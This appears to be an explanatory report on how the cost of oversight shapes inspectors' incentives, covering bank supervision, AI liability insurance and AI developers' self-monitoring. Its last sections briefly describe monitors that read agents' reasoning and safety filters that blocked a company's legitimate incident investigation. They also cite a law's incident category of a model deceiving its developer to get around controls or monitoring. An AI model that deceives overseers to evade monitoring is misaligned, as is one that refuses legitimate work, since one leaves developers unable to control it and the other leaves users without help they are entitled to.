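Resident examiners can learn how a bank works and ask for documents the same day, but they may also come to share the bankers' view of the bank. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its own supervision, and he reported that examiners were too deferential to the banks. Supervisors can reduce this risk by rotating staff between banks. AI companies have begun hosting outside evaluators, who could become too deferential in a similar way.

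Banks pay for the OCC's examiners. According to the OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*, each bank pays a charge called an assessment twice a year, based mainly on its assets. The OCC also charges $131 an hour for certain special examinations.

A bank in poor condition pays more. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and the OCC adds a surcharge of 50% to the assessment for a rating of 3 and 100% for a 4 or 5, calculated on no more than $250 billion of assets. A bank with a basic assessment of $10 million would pay $15 million after a downgrade from 2 to 3. The OCC therefore collects more after giving a poor rating, whereas the auditors in Gujarat risked losing a client. But the surcharge gives the bank another reason to dispute the rating or look for a different regulator.

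It is hard to say how much this supervision achieves. US regulators spend billions of dollars a year on it, yet there is little direct evidence on whether examiners learn anything that market participants do not already know, as Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) point out. Examiners' assessments are confidential, so outsiders can rarely check their accuracy.

### How far banks understate risk

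Large corporate loans offer a way to test banks' estimates, because several banks often own parts of the same loan and their estimates of the borrower's chance of default should be similar. Plosser and Santos compared estimates that 15 large banks reported to US regulators for 14,870 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate for the same loan.

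Some banks were consistently more optimistic than others. One reported default probabilities that averaged 25% below the median, while another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated default probability 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the estimate for the median loan. Across loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by roughly a third.

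Banks short of capital might simply be more optimistic, or choose loans they consider unusually safe. Plosser and Santos tested several such explanations:

- When they compared each bank with itself over time, its estimates were still lower when it had less capital. A permanently optimistic outlook would not produce that pattern.
- The effect was larger for riskier loans and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more capital.
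- It was also larger for private companies, about which less public information exists to contradict the bank.
- Estimates from banks with less capital did a worse job of explaining the interest rates those banks charged. This suggests that the banks set prices using information that they left out of the estimates they reported.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the study, reached the same conclusion. The results are good evidence that the need for capital biased the estimates, but they compare banks only with each other, so they do not show which bank was right about a borrower. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their official capital requirements.

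*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares banks' risk estimates with actual defaults. German banks moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages, so for a time a bank might have one loan to a company under its own model and another under standard rules. The paper finds that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

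An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. The 0.7-point gap in the worked example, between 0.8% and 1.5%, falls within that range. Loans that banks made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than other loans, despite having lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew about the extra risk.

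German regulators had to approve these models before banks could use them to set capital requirements, and the banks had to validate them internally, but neither check prevented the bias. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would protect the financial system better than complex ones. The case for simpler rules is strongest where examiners cannot easily tell whether an error that benefits the bank was an honest mistake. But regulators allowed models partly because uniform risk weights encourage banks to choose the riskiest loans within each category.

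### Two examiners, one bank

Public examiners can also disagree about the same bank. In the United States, state and federal agencies share supervision of state-chartered banks. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, with examinations usually 12 or 18 months apart. The schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, so across many banks, state and federal examiners should find about the same number of problems.

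*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners' ratings, on the 1-to-5 scale, from 1996 to 2010. It found that federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the more serious ones, to 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing their federal colleagues' decisions. They disagreed most on the quality of management, which leaves examiners the most room for judgment.

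Banks behaved differently depending on who examined them. After a federal examination, they reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Some seem to have begun making these changes shortly before federal examiners arrived, which would make the difference between the two sets of examiners look smaller than it was.

Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate. State examiners might have known local banks better, or regulators might reasonably have alternated quick checks with thorough ones. But more banks failed where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider, and a bank whose gap was one standard deviation larger was about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove leniency caused the failures, and that the ideal number of failures is not zero. In the version of *Inconsistent Regulators* published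 in 2014, they say only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective. State regulators objected to the findings, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, and their national association sent the researchers a formal response, CSBS (2012).

The local economy best explained the leniency. An increase of one standard deviation in local unemployment widened the gap between federal and state ratings by about half. State officials may have worried that a harsh rating would make their state lose a bank or cut off local businesses from credit. An overseer can be too lenient for reasons that have little to do with who pays it.

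States that devoted more of their supervisory budgets to training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings closer to those of federal examiners. Neither the overall budget relative to banks' assets nor the number of examiners per bank had a consistent effect. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

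### Competing for banks that pay fees

An American bank has some choice of regulator, unlike a company that needs FDA approval. It can operate under a national charter, supervised by the OCC, or under a state charter, supervised by the state together with the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The federal agencies generally do not charge a small state bank for examinations. The Federal Reserve covers the cost with income from its own investments, and the FDIC uses the premiums that banks pay for deposit insurance. A state bank therefore mainly pays its state's fees, which tend to be lower than the OCC's.

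The choice can be useful because a bank can escape a slow or unreasonable regulator, and regulators have a reason to drop pointless rules. But a regulator that depends on fees loses income whenever a bank leaves, and a strict rating may encourage a bank to leave.

#### The Office of Thrift Supervision

From 1989 to 2011, a separate agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised thrifts, which are savings banks that specialize in mortgages. Assessments on the thrifts funded the agency, and a lender could come under its supervision by changing its charter. Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, did so in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which found that Countrywide moved because the OCC was scrutinizing its property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve disapproved of one of Countrywide's riskier types of mortgage.

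The OTS's biggest payer was Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift that provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but the OTS had seldom forced the company to correct them. The examiners were therefore reporting problems, and the failure was in how their superiors responded.

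The FDIC, which would have to pay insured depositors if Washington Mutual failed, pressed for a lower rating of the thrift in the summer of 2008. The OTS resisted until September 18. Washington Mutual failed a week later, in the largest bank failure in US history. The failure would have exhausted the deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan had not bought the thrift's assets.

Fees are not the only possible explanation. The OTS had a mission to support home lending, its leaders favored light regulation, and large banks under the OCC and the Federal Reserve also got into serious trouble. Still, an agency that gets an eighth of its income from one company has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting it, and the overseer that pushed hardest for a downgrade was the one that stood to lose money if the bank failed. In 2011, Congress abolished the OTS and divided its work among the remaining regulators.

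#### The OCC's fees today

Regulators have kept competing for banks since the OTS closed. The OCC is cutting most of its assessment rates by 25% for 2027. It says it is doing so because its surplus has grown beyond what it needs and because lower rates support its efforts to "encourage new entrants to the federal banking system". Banks that leave the OCC early enough in a half-year get part of their assessment back.

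Regulatory Report describes a 16% rate increase planned for 2025 on assets above $40 billion. In August 2025, the OCC (2025) announced its fifth rate cut since 2017, and the agency's head attributed the savings to better technology and a narrower focus on significant financial risks.

A large surplus is a sensible reason to lower fees, and low fees don't necessarily make supervision lenient. But the agency that sets the fees also wants more banks to supervise. If a recession reduces its income and increases the number of troubled banks, it will need to raise fees when banks can least afford them and have the most to gain from leaving.

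### A supervisor that banks cannot replace

Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, which national authorities supervised before. A French or German bank of that size cannot choose a different supervisor without moving its headquarters outside the ECB's jurisdiction.

Banks cover the full cost. The ECB's *Total annual fees* lists €690 million for 2025. Large banks paid €659.1 million of that, or about €5.8 million on average for each of the 113 banking groups under direct supervision. According to the ECB's annual report on supervision, the fee equals 0.19% of large banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. The ECB says large banks split a tenth of their total in roughly equal minimum payments, and the rest depends on their size and risk.

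The ECB calculates the fee after the end of the year, from what it spent. If a bank that paid €20 million left and costs stayed the same, the other large banks would pay about 3% more and the ECB would lose no income. The OTS, by contrast, would have lost 12% to 15% of its income if Washington Mutual had left. The ECB imposed €28.5 million in penalties in 2025, but it cannot use them to reduce the fee or expand its supervisory budget.

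The ECB's Governing Council, made up of the ECB's own board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, sets that budget, and supervised banks have no vote on it. The budget can still be tight. The planned limit for 2026 is €706.7 million, only 0.4% more than the plan for 2025, and the ECB warns that it will have less room to respond to unexpected events.

The ECB regularly checks banks' models. About 8% of its 2,549 decisions on individual banks in 2025, or roughly 200, concerned internal models. It has replaced some of the consultants who helped investigate models with its own staff, which should make it less dependent on firms that may also want work from banks. It spent €37.1 million on consultants for core supervision in 2025, €5 million less than the year before. Some of its experts now help other EU authorities oversee technology companies that are critical to banks, a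 group that may come to include AI developers.

Moving supervision to the ECB made it stricter and more consistent. *Supranational supervision* finds that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital for loans to the same company than banks that stayed under national supervisors. National supervisors had also treated larger banks more favorably, and the ECB ended that.

The change also had drawbacks. Banks' risk models became less informative under the ECB, and some especially risky lending moved to smaller banks outside its direct supervision. Companies that relied on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employed fewer people. Some of that lending may have been too risky, but a supervisor that applies one standard everywhere can miss things a local supervisor would know.

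A single supervisor also has no rival to challenge its mistakes in the way that the FDIC challenged the OTS over Washington Mutual. Banks can appeal ECB decisions, but they have no reason to appeal one that is too lenient.

Even in a compulsory system, a large enough company may find it worthwhile to leave a country whose levy is much higher than its neighbors'. In 2018 Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, moved its headquarters from Sweden to Finland and so came under the ECB's supervision. Sweden had planned to increase its levy for handling failing banks, which is separate from the fees for supervision, and Nordea expected the move to save it about €1 billion over time. It was not seeking lenient examiners, since by most accounts its new supervisor was stricter.

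## Can insurers be made to pay for inspections?

The FDIC pressed for a lower rating of Washington Mutual, and it stood to lose money if the thrift failed. An AI vendor's liability insurer is in a similar position. It pays when the vendor is legally responsible for harm its product does to someone, so it has a reason to look for faults early.

The vendor still pays for the inspection through its premium. But the insurer picks the inspector and loses money if the inspector overlooks a serious fault, so the inspector has a stronger financial reason to report honestly than an auditor in Gujarat did. However, an insurer inspects only when it expects to profit from doing so, and most AI policies on sale in 2026 are too small to make a thorough inspection profitable.

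### When an inspection pays for itself

An insurer gains from an inspection that costs less than the claims it prevents during the policy:

*d* × *L* > *c*

Here *d* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *L* is what the insurer would pay for one, and *c* is the cost of the inspection.

Suppose an AI vendor has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and fixing the faults an inspector finds would halve that chance. The inspection costs $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for a limited audit. An insurer that covers the whole loss and pays for the inspection avoids $1 million in expected claims over the year, for an expected net gain of $700,000.

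The table varies the terms of the policy. The three-year rows assume that the repairs last three years and the premium stays the same.

| Policy | Expected claims prevented | Insurer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million limit, one year | $1,000,000 | +$700,000 |
| $25 million limit, one year | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
| $25 million limit, client stays three years | $750,000 | +$450,000 |
| $25 million limit, 50% chance each year that the client leaves | $437,500 | +$137,500 |
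| $50 million limit, one year, half the claims arrive too late to count | $250,000 | −$50,000 |

The inspection prevents $1 million of expected harm a year in every row, so it is worth doing from the public's point of view. The insurer would skip it if the policy had a low limit and lasted only one year.

An insurer gains more from an inspection if it keeps the client for longer, but rivals make that difficult. Once the vendor has fixed its faults, another insurer can offer it a lower premium without having paid for the inspection. The first insurer then has to either match the offer and give up its gain, or lose the client. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a vendor that has become safer may decide to buy no insurance at all.

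A fault that affects many clients at once creates a different problem. If 100 clients with $25 million limits all rely on the same underlying model, one defect could cost the insurer $2.5 billion. Inspecting the model itself could protect all 100 clients, while inspecting how each one uses it would not remove the defect. But the model's developer may not be the insurer's customer and has no duty to let the inspector in. Insurers usually protect themselves by keeping limits low or excluding such losses, which also reduces what they gain from inspecting.

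Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers counter it by leaving the client to pay part of each loss and by charging riskier clients more. Insurance with inspections makes the public safer only if the inspections prevent more harm than the company's reduced care causes.

### Boilers, fuel tanks and nuclear plants

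Steam boilers suited insurers well because inspectors could see corrosion and test safety valves, what they learned from one boiler applied to the next, and an explosion at one factory seldom caused one at another. In 1865 a boiler explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people, and the following year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined the boilers it insured, and their wages took up much of the premium income. Many US states later accepted inspections by qualified insurance inspectors in place of public inspections.

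German boiler owners arranged inspections differently. After an explosion at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local owners formed an association to inspect each other's boilers and shared the expense. Similar associations grew into today's TÜV companies, including TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants more than a century later. This long tradition of inspection did not make up for a difference in incentives. The boiler owners were paying to protect their own factories and workers, whereas PIP was paying for a certificate it needed to sell its implants, and the fault harmed patients.

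Better steel and new laws also made boilers safer, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors achieved. Underground fuel tanks provide a clearer test. In Michigan, a state fund used to cover the cost of cleaning up leaks, however risky the tank was. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20% after the state ended the fund and owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks.

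#### Nuclear insurers

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they could not get adequate insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability, required them to carry insurance and committed government money to back that insurance. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the private cover through what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

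ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those it considers riskier. Trout reports that these surcharges are consistent with the findings of the public regulator and with a confidential industry safety index. ANI has a monopoly on this compulsory cover, so it can inspect a plant without worrying that a rival will take the client.

ANI and its predecessors also had very few accidents to learn from, yet they seem to have judged the danger fairly well. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, their premiums implied about one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study had estimated one every 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of the accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. However, premiums also include a margin for profit and caution, which makes the implied risk look higher.

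Plant owners also inspect each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and give it a confidential grade. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer (one owned by its customers), considers the grades when it sets premiums for insurance against damage to the plants themselves.

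Nuclear plant owners have a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an accident that exhausts one plant's insurance can cost every owner up to about $160 million per reactor. The owner of a well-run plant therefore benefits when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) finds a problem at a badly run one.

Insurers deserve only part of the credit for this record, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant and stations its own inspectors there. The industry is also unusually easy to oversee, because it has fewer than 100 reactors, all at known locations, and their owners historically competed little with each other. AI developers would find it harder to open their systems to a rival's engineers.

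### Cyber insurance did less for security

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers did little to improve their clients' security in more than two decades of selling cyber policies. Most insurers rely on questionnaires, which often miss technical details such as how a client set up its encryption. Insurers base premiums mainly on a client's revenue and industry, so a company that spends more on security may save little or nothing on insurance.

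Insurers could run better tests, but clients and brokers press them to keep checks light, and a strict insurer risks losing business to a lenient one. Insurers also lack evidence about which precautions work best, partly because the lawyers they hire after an attack sometimes keep the details out of written records. This reduces the client's liability if someone sues, but it doesn't make another attack less likely.

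Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, also found that market pressures limit insurers' influence on security. Talesh and Cunningham (2021) concluded that insurers' growing use of data and technology to assess clients had a minimal and largely symbolic effect on how insurers behave.

The strongest counterexample is multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with helping to make it standard. It is an easier case than most security problems because it is cheap, useful to almost every client and easy for insurers to ask about.

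Insurers have made money while checking their clients only lightly. In 2017, a year with two worldwide cyberattacks, US cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout. Ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums. An insurer can collect enough from its clients as a group without knowing which of them are careful, so it can succeed without funding much oversight.

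### Which insurers cover AI in late 2026

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, and insurers have generally treated AI losses like any others. That is starting to change. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI.

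More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report. They include AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley. Regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. Berkley's wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose its cover over a false allegation that AI was used.

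Insurers with permission to exclude AI do not necessarily use it. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Insurance Insider's sources seldom see American insurers using the exclusions, partly because falling prices for liability insurance make it harder to offer clients less coverage. But *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that insurers are rapidly adding them when policies come up for renewal. No public count settles which account is right.

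Excluding AI from a policy removes the insurer's reason to inspect it. Ignoring AI has a similar effect, because an insurer that doesn't know it is covering a risk won't inspect it. A July 2026 industry report cited by CSIS estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention the agents or charge for the risk.

#### The specialist policies

A small group of companies sells policies designed for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The checks vary widely:

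- Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. It agrees on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. It has evaluated at least one insured product, a mortgage-screening tool, itself.
- Armilla covers errors, poor performance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million. It arranges policies for insurers at Lloyd's of London, who supply the money for claims.
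- Beazley asks clients structured questions about how they manage AI, which is closer to the questionnaires of cyber insurance.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, offers up to $50 million for clients whose AI agents meet its own standard, AIUC-1.

At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a premium of several hundred thousand dollars would barely pay for one limited audit and would leave nothing for claims. Insurers selling policies of this size need much cheaper tests, or clients who pay for testing separately.

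Frontier developers can buy more insurance, but not nearly enough for the claims they face. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds.

#### Who tests under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, privacy and effects on society. To get a certificate, a vendor has to pass technical tests, including simulated attacks, and an audit of its policies and records. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, more often than the annual reviews common in other industries. But a vendor that updates its agent just after a test could run the new version for almost three months before the next one.

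AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor hires an accredited auditor to collect the other evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, markets the service to the companies whose agents would be certified. The vendor therefore pays for its own audit, even though the audit leads to an insurance policy.

AIUC has a reason to turn away dangerous products if it shares the cost of insurance claims, but it also sells certificates, which gives it a reason to pass as many vendors as possible. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much AIUC earns from insurance and from certificates, and how much of a claim it pays. A buyer would need those figures to judge the certificate. The same concern applies to any company that arranges cover for a commission while another insurer pays the claims.

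### Can insurers act as private regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the best-known case for relying on insurers, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers already do much of what regulators do. Insurers estimate the risk of harm, decide which precautions are worth requiring, monitor clients and investigate accidents. They can also raise a client's premium without waiting for a new law, and those that misjudge risks lose out to competitors.

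In 1959, for example, car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Because insurers shared the cost, no single company had to fund research that its rivals could use for free. Anyone buying a car can see the results. Trout points out that a few large insurers could organize this more easily than millions of drivers. AIUC's founders and Trout, who is affiliated with the company, hope for something similar in AI (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*), but they have a commercial interest in the idea.

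#### Losses too large to insure

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the policy limit, and the threat of lawsuits deters a company only up to the amount that would bankrupt it. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so neither company would lose more money if even more people died.

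Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. An insurer would therefore gain at most a fifth of the benefit of preventing a $100 billion disaster. Alphabet and Microsoft could pay victims $20 billion themselves, so the main reason for them to be insured is that an outsider would price risks their managers may underestimate.

#### Unclear liability

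Insurers pay only for harm that someone is legally responsible for. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a California policy report argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the cost of their risks unless liability law does so first.

Contracts often shift the cost of harm to companies with little power to prevent it. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for some copyright claims. If a hospital builds a tool on OpenAI's model and a fault injures patients, the hospital's insurer may have to pay most of the damages. But the hospital can't give that insurer access to the model, and Goyal and colleagues showed that some faults are hard to detect without such access.

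Many lawsuits also require proof that the company was negligent, meaning less careful than it should have been. Courts often judge this by what is normal in the industry. Trout notes that an insurer covering a whole industry might then prefer to keep that industry's standards low, because safety research that raised them would make more of the insurer's clients liable.

#### Little claims data

AI losses have ranged from C$812, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. There are too few claims between those extremes to show what a typical one costs. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

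The nuclear insurers got around this obstacle by relying on engineering when they had almost no claims to study. But engineers broadly agreed on what made a reactor safe. Schwarcz and Wolff see no such agreement about AI systems, so an insurer could pay for thorough inspections and still demand the wrong precautions. They want governments to require incident reports, which would help both insurers and regulators.

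Abraham and Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is developing, as one did for cyber insurance. They may well be right that companies will be able to buy cover, but the record of cyber insurance suggests that cover alone would not produce good oversight.

### What compulsory insurance would change

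A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would extend coverage to companies that would otherwise go without. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for such a requirement, modeled on the one for nuclear power. The effect on inspections would depend heavily on how much coverage the law required.

Suppose thorough inspections would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 0.4% to 0.2%. If the developer must carry $100 million of insurance, its insurer avoids $200,000 a year in expected claims, less than the price of a limited audit. If the developer must carry $2 billion, the insurer avoids $4 million a year, which could pay for the continuous access and specialized checks that Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost several million dollars a year.

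Trout recommends the larger amount, but only for a few frontier developers and specified catastrophes. After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and expects few to offer more than $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. To reach $2 billion, the government would probably have to press developers to form a mutual or make insurers pool their money, as they did for nuclear power.

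The law would also have to prevent developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive would satisfy a requirement to be insured, but the developer would still choose the inspector and pay for its own accidents, much as in vendor self-monitoring.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would give them a reason to check each other, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. It would also put the inspector under the control of the companies it inspects. If the mutual had only a handful of members, one large developer could have considerable influence over its budget and standards. A pool run by outside insurers would be more independent, but the insurers would probably charge more and know less about the technology.

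Governments may still have to cover the largest losses. CSIS proposes that governments pay only after developers and insurers have used up their own money. The July industry report suggests about $500 million of private insurance per developer, followed by a shared industry fund in the low tens of billions. Government cover that started earlier or was free would weaken the incentive to inspect.

#### Clearer liability

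Strict liability would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. Insurers would then have less to gain from hiring lawyers to argue about negligence and more to gain from preventing accidents. But Geistfeld, in a paper summarized on LexBlog, warns that strict liability could make insurance as a whole much more expensive. Developers' insurers would pay for injuries that victims' health insurance already covers, and customers would pay for this through higher prices.

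Europe has moved only partway toward clearer rules. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products now explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. CSIS quotes a legal scholar who doubts the revised directive will do much, because it keeps most of the limits that made the earlier version hard for victims to use.

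None of these changes would automatically make inspectors' findings public. Insurers normally keep inspection reports private, and INPO's grades are confidential too. A law making insurance compulsory could also require insurers to report serious faults to a regulator. Developers might then show inspectors less, unless the law also gave insurers a right of access and let them cancel the policy of any developer that refused.

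## How well do AI companies monitor their own systems?

Insurers inspect few AI systems thoroughly, so most routine checking of frontier AI falls to the developers, who pay for it themselves. They see more of their systems than any outsider can, and they can act within minutes. But they set the budget for this work and usually decide what the public learns from it.

### What developers do

Much of the work after release is catching misuse. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes filters that detect dangerous hacking requests and block them before they reach its models. Its coding agent, Codex, has standing instructions to avoid harmful actions. OpenAI also recommends that customers turn on "auto-review", in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

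Developers also investigate suspicious accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it later linked to the Chinese government was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned victims and published its findings that November. It could see the whole campaign, which no single target could have seen from its own systems.

Filters can also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, it tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards rejected its requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to a model running on its own computers.

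Developers log what agents do and use other models to read the logs. These monitors can also read an agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons through a task. Before July 2026, OpenAI focused this monitoring on the coding agents its own staff used and paid less attention to models in research tests.

AI companies tend to re-test their systems around product launches. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no schedule for re-testing an unchanged model after release, even if customers find new uses for it.

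### What it costs

OpenAI's technical report promises much wider monitoring and responders on call at all hours, but it gives no staff numbers or budget for either.

The company has disclosed one large expense. At a security conference in August 2026, its staff said they had used 3 million hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and had scanned more than 7 billion logs. That is equivalent to about 7,500 chips running around the clock since the investigation began. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that this much computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, and probably about $7 million.

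That is broadly comparable to a year of continuous outside auditing at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. An outsider would pay more than OpenAI for the same computing, because OpenAI reportedly earns a margin of about 70% on the computing it sells. At that margin, computing that costs OpenAI $7 million would sell for roughly $23 million.

Forlini notes that OpenAI may have diverted the computing from research instead of buying more. That would have slowed research, and an OpenAI engineer did say that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". But a company can reverse that choice when a competitor gets ahead, and it can do so without announcing a budget cut because the chips remain in use.

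### What the law makes companies pay for

Two EU duties to monitor or report on AI systems have yet to take effect, while the duties on frontier models already apply.

| Law | Who it covers | Applies from | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for systems built into certain regulated products | Collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life |
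| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same dates | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025 | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 1, 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |

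#### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty of continuous oversight. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, will have to write a monitoring plan and keep checking at its own expense whether the software still meets the act's requirements. Medical device manufacturers already have a similar duty under other EU rules.

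The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2028 as the date for systems built into products under EU safety law. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so the seller of the hiring tool has another 16 months before the act requires it to pay for monitoring.

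Under Article 73, the deadline for reporting a serious incident will shorten to 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and to two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the company must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the analysis. This prevents the company from fixing a fault before anyone else can study it.

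#### Frontier models

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes these duties from the one in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose large-scale risks. According to the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026.

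Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to providing processes and resources for handling incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Neither the duty nor this commitment specifies how many people or how much money is enough.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

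- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without permission, causing death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

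The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

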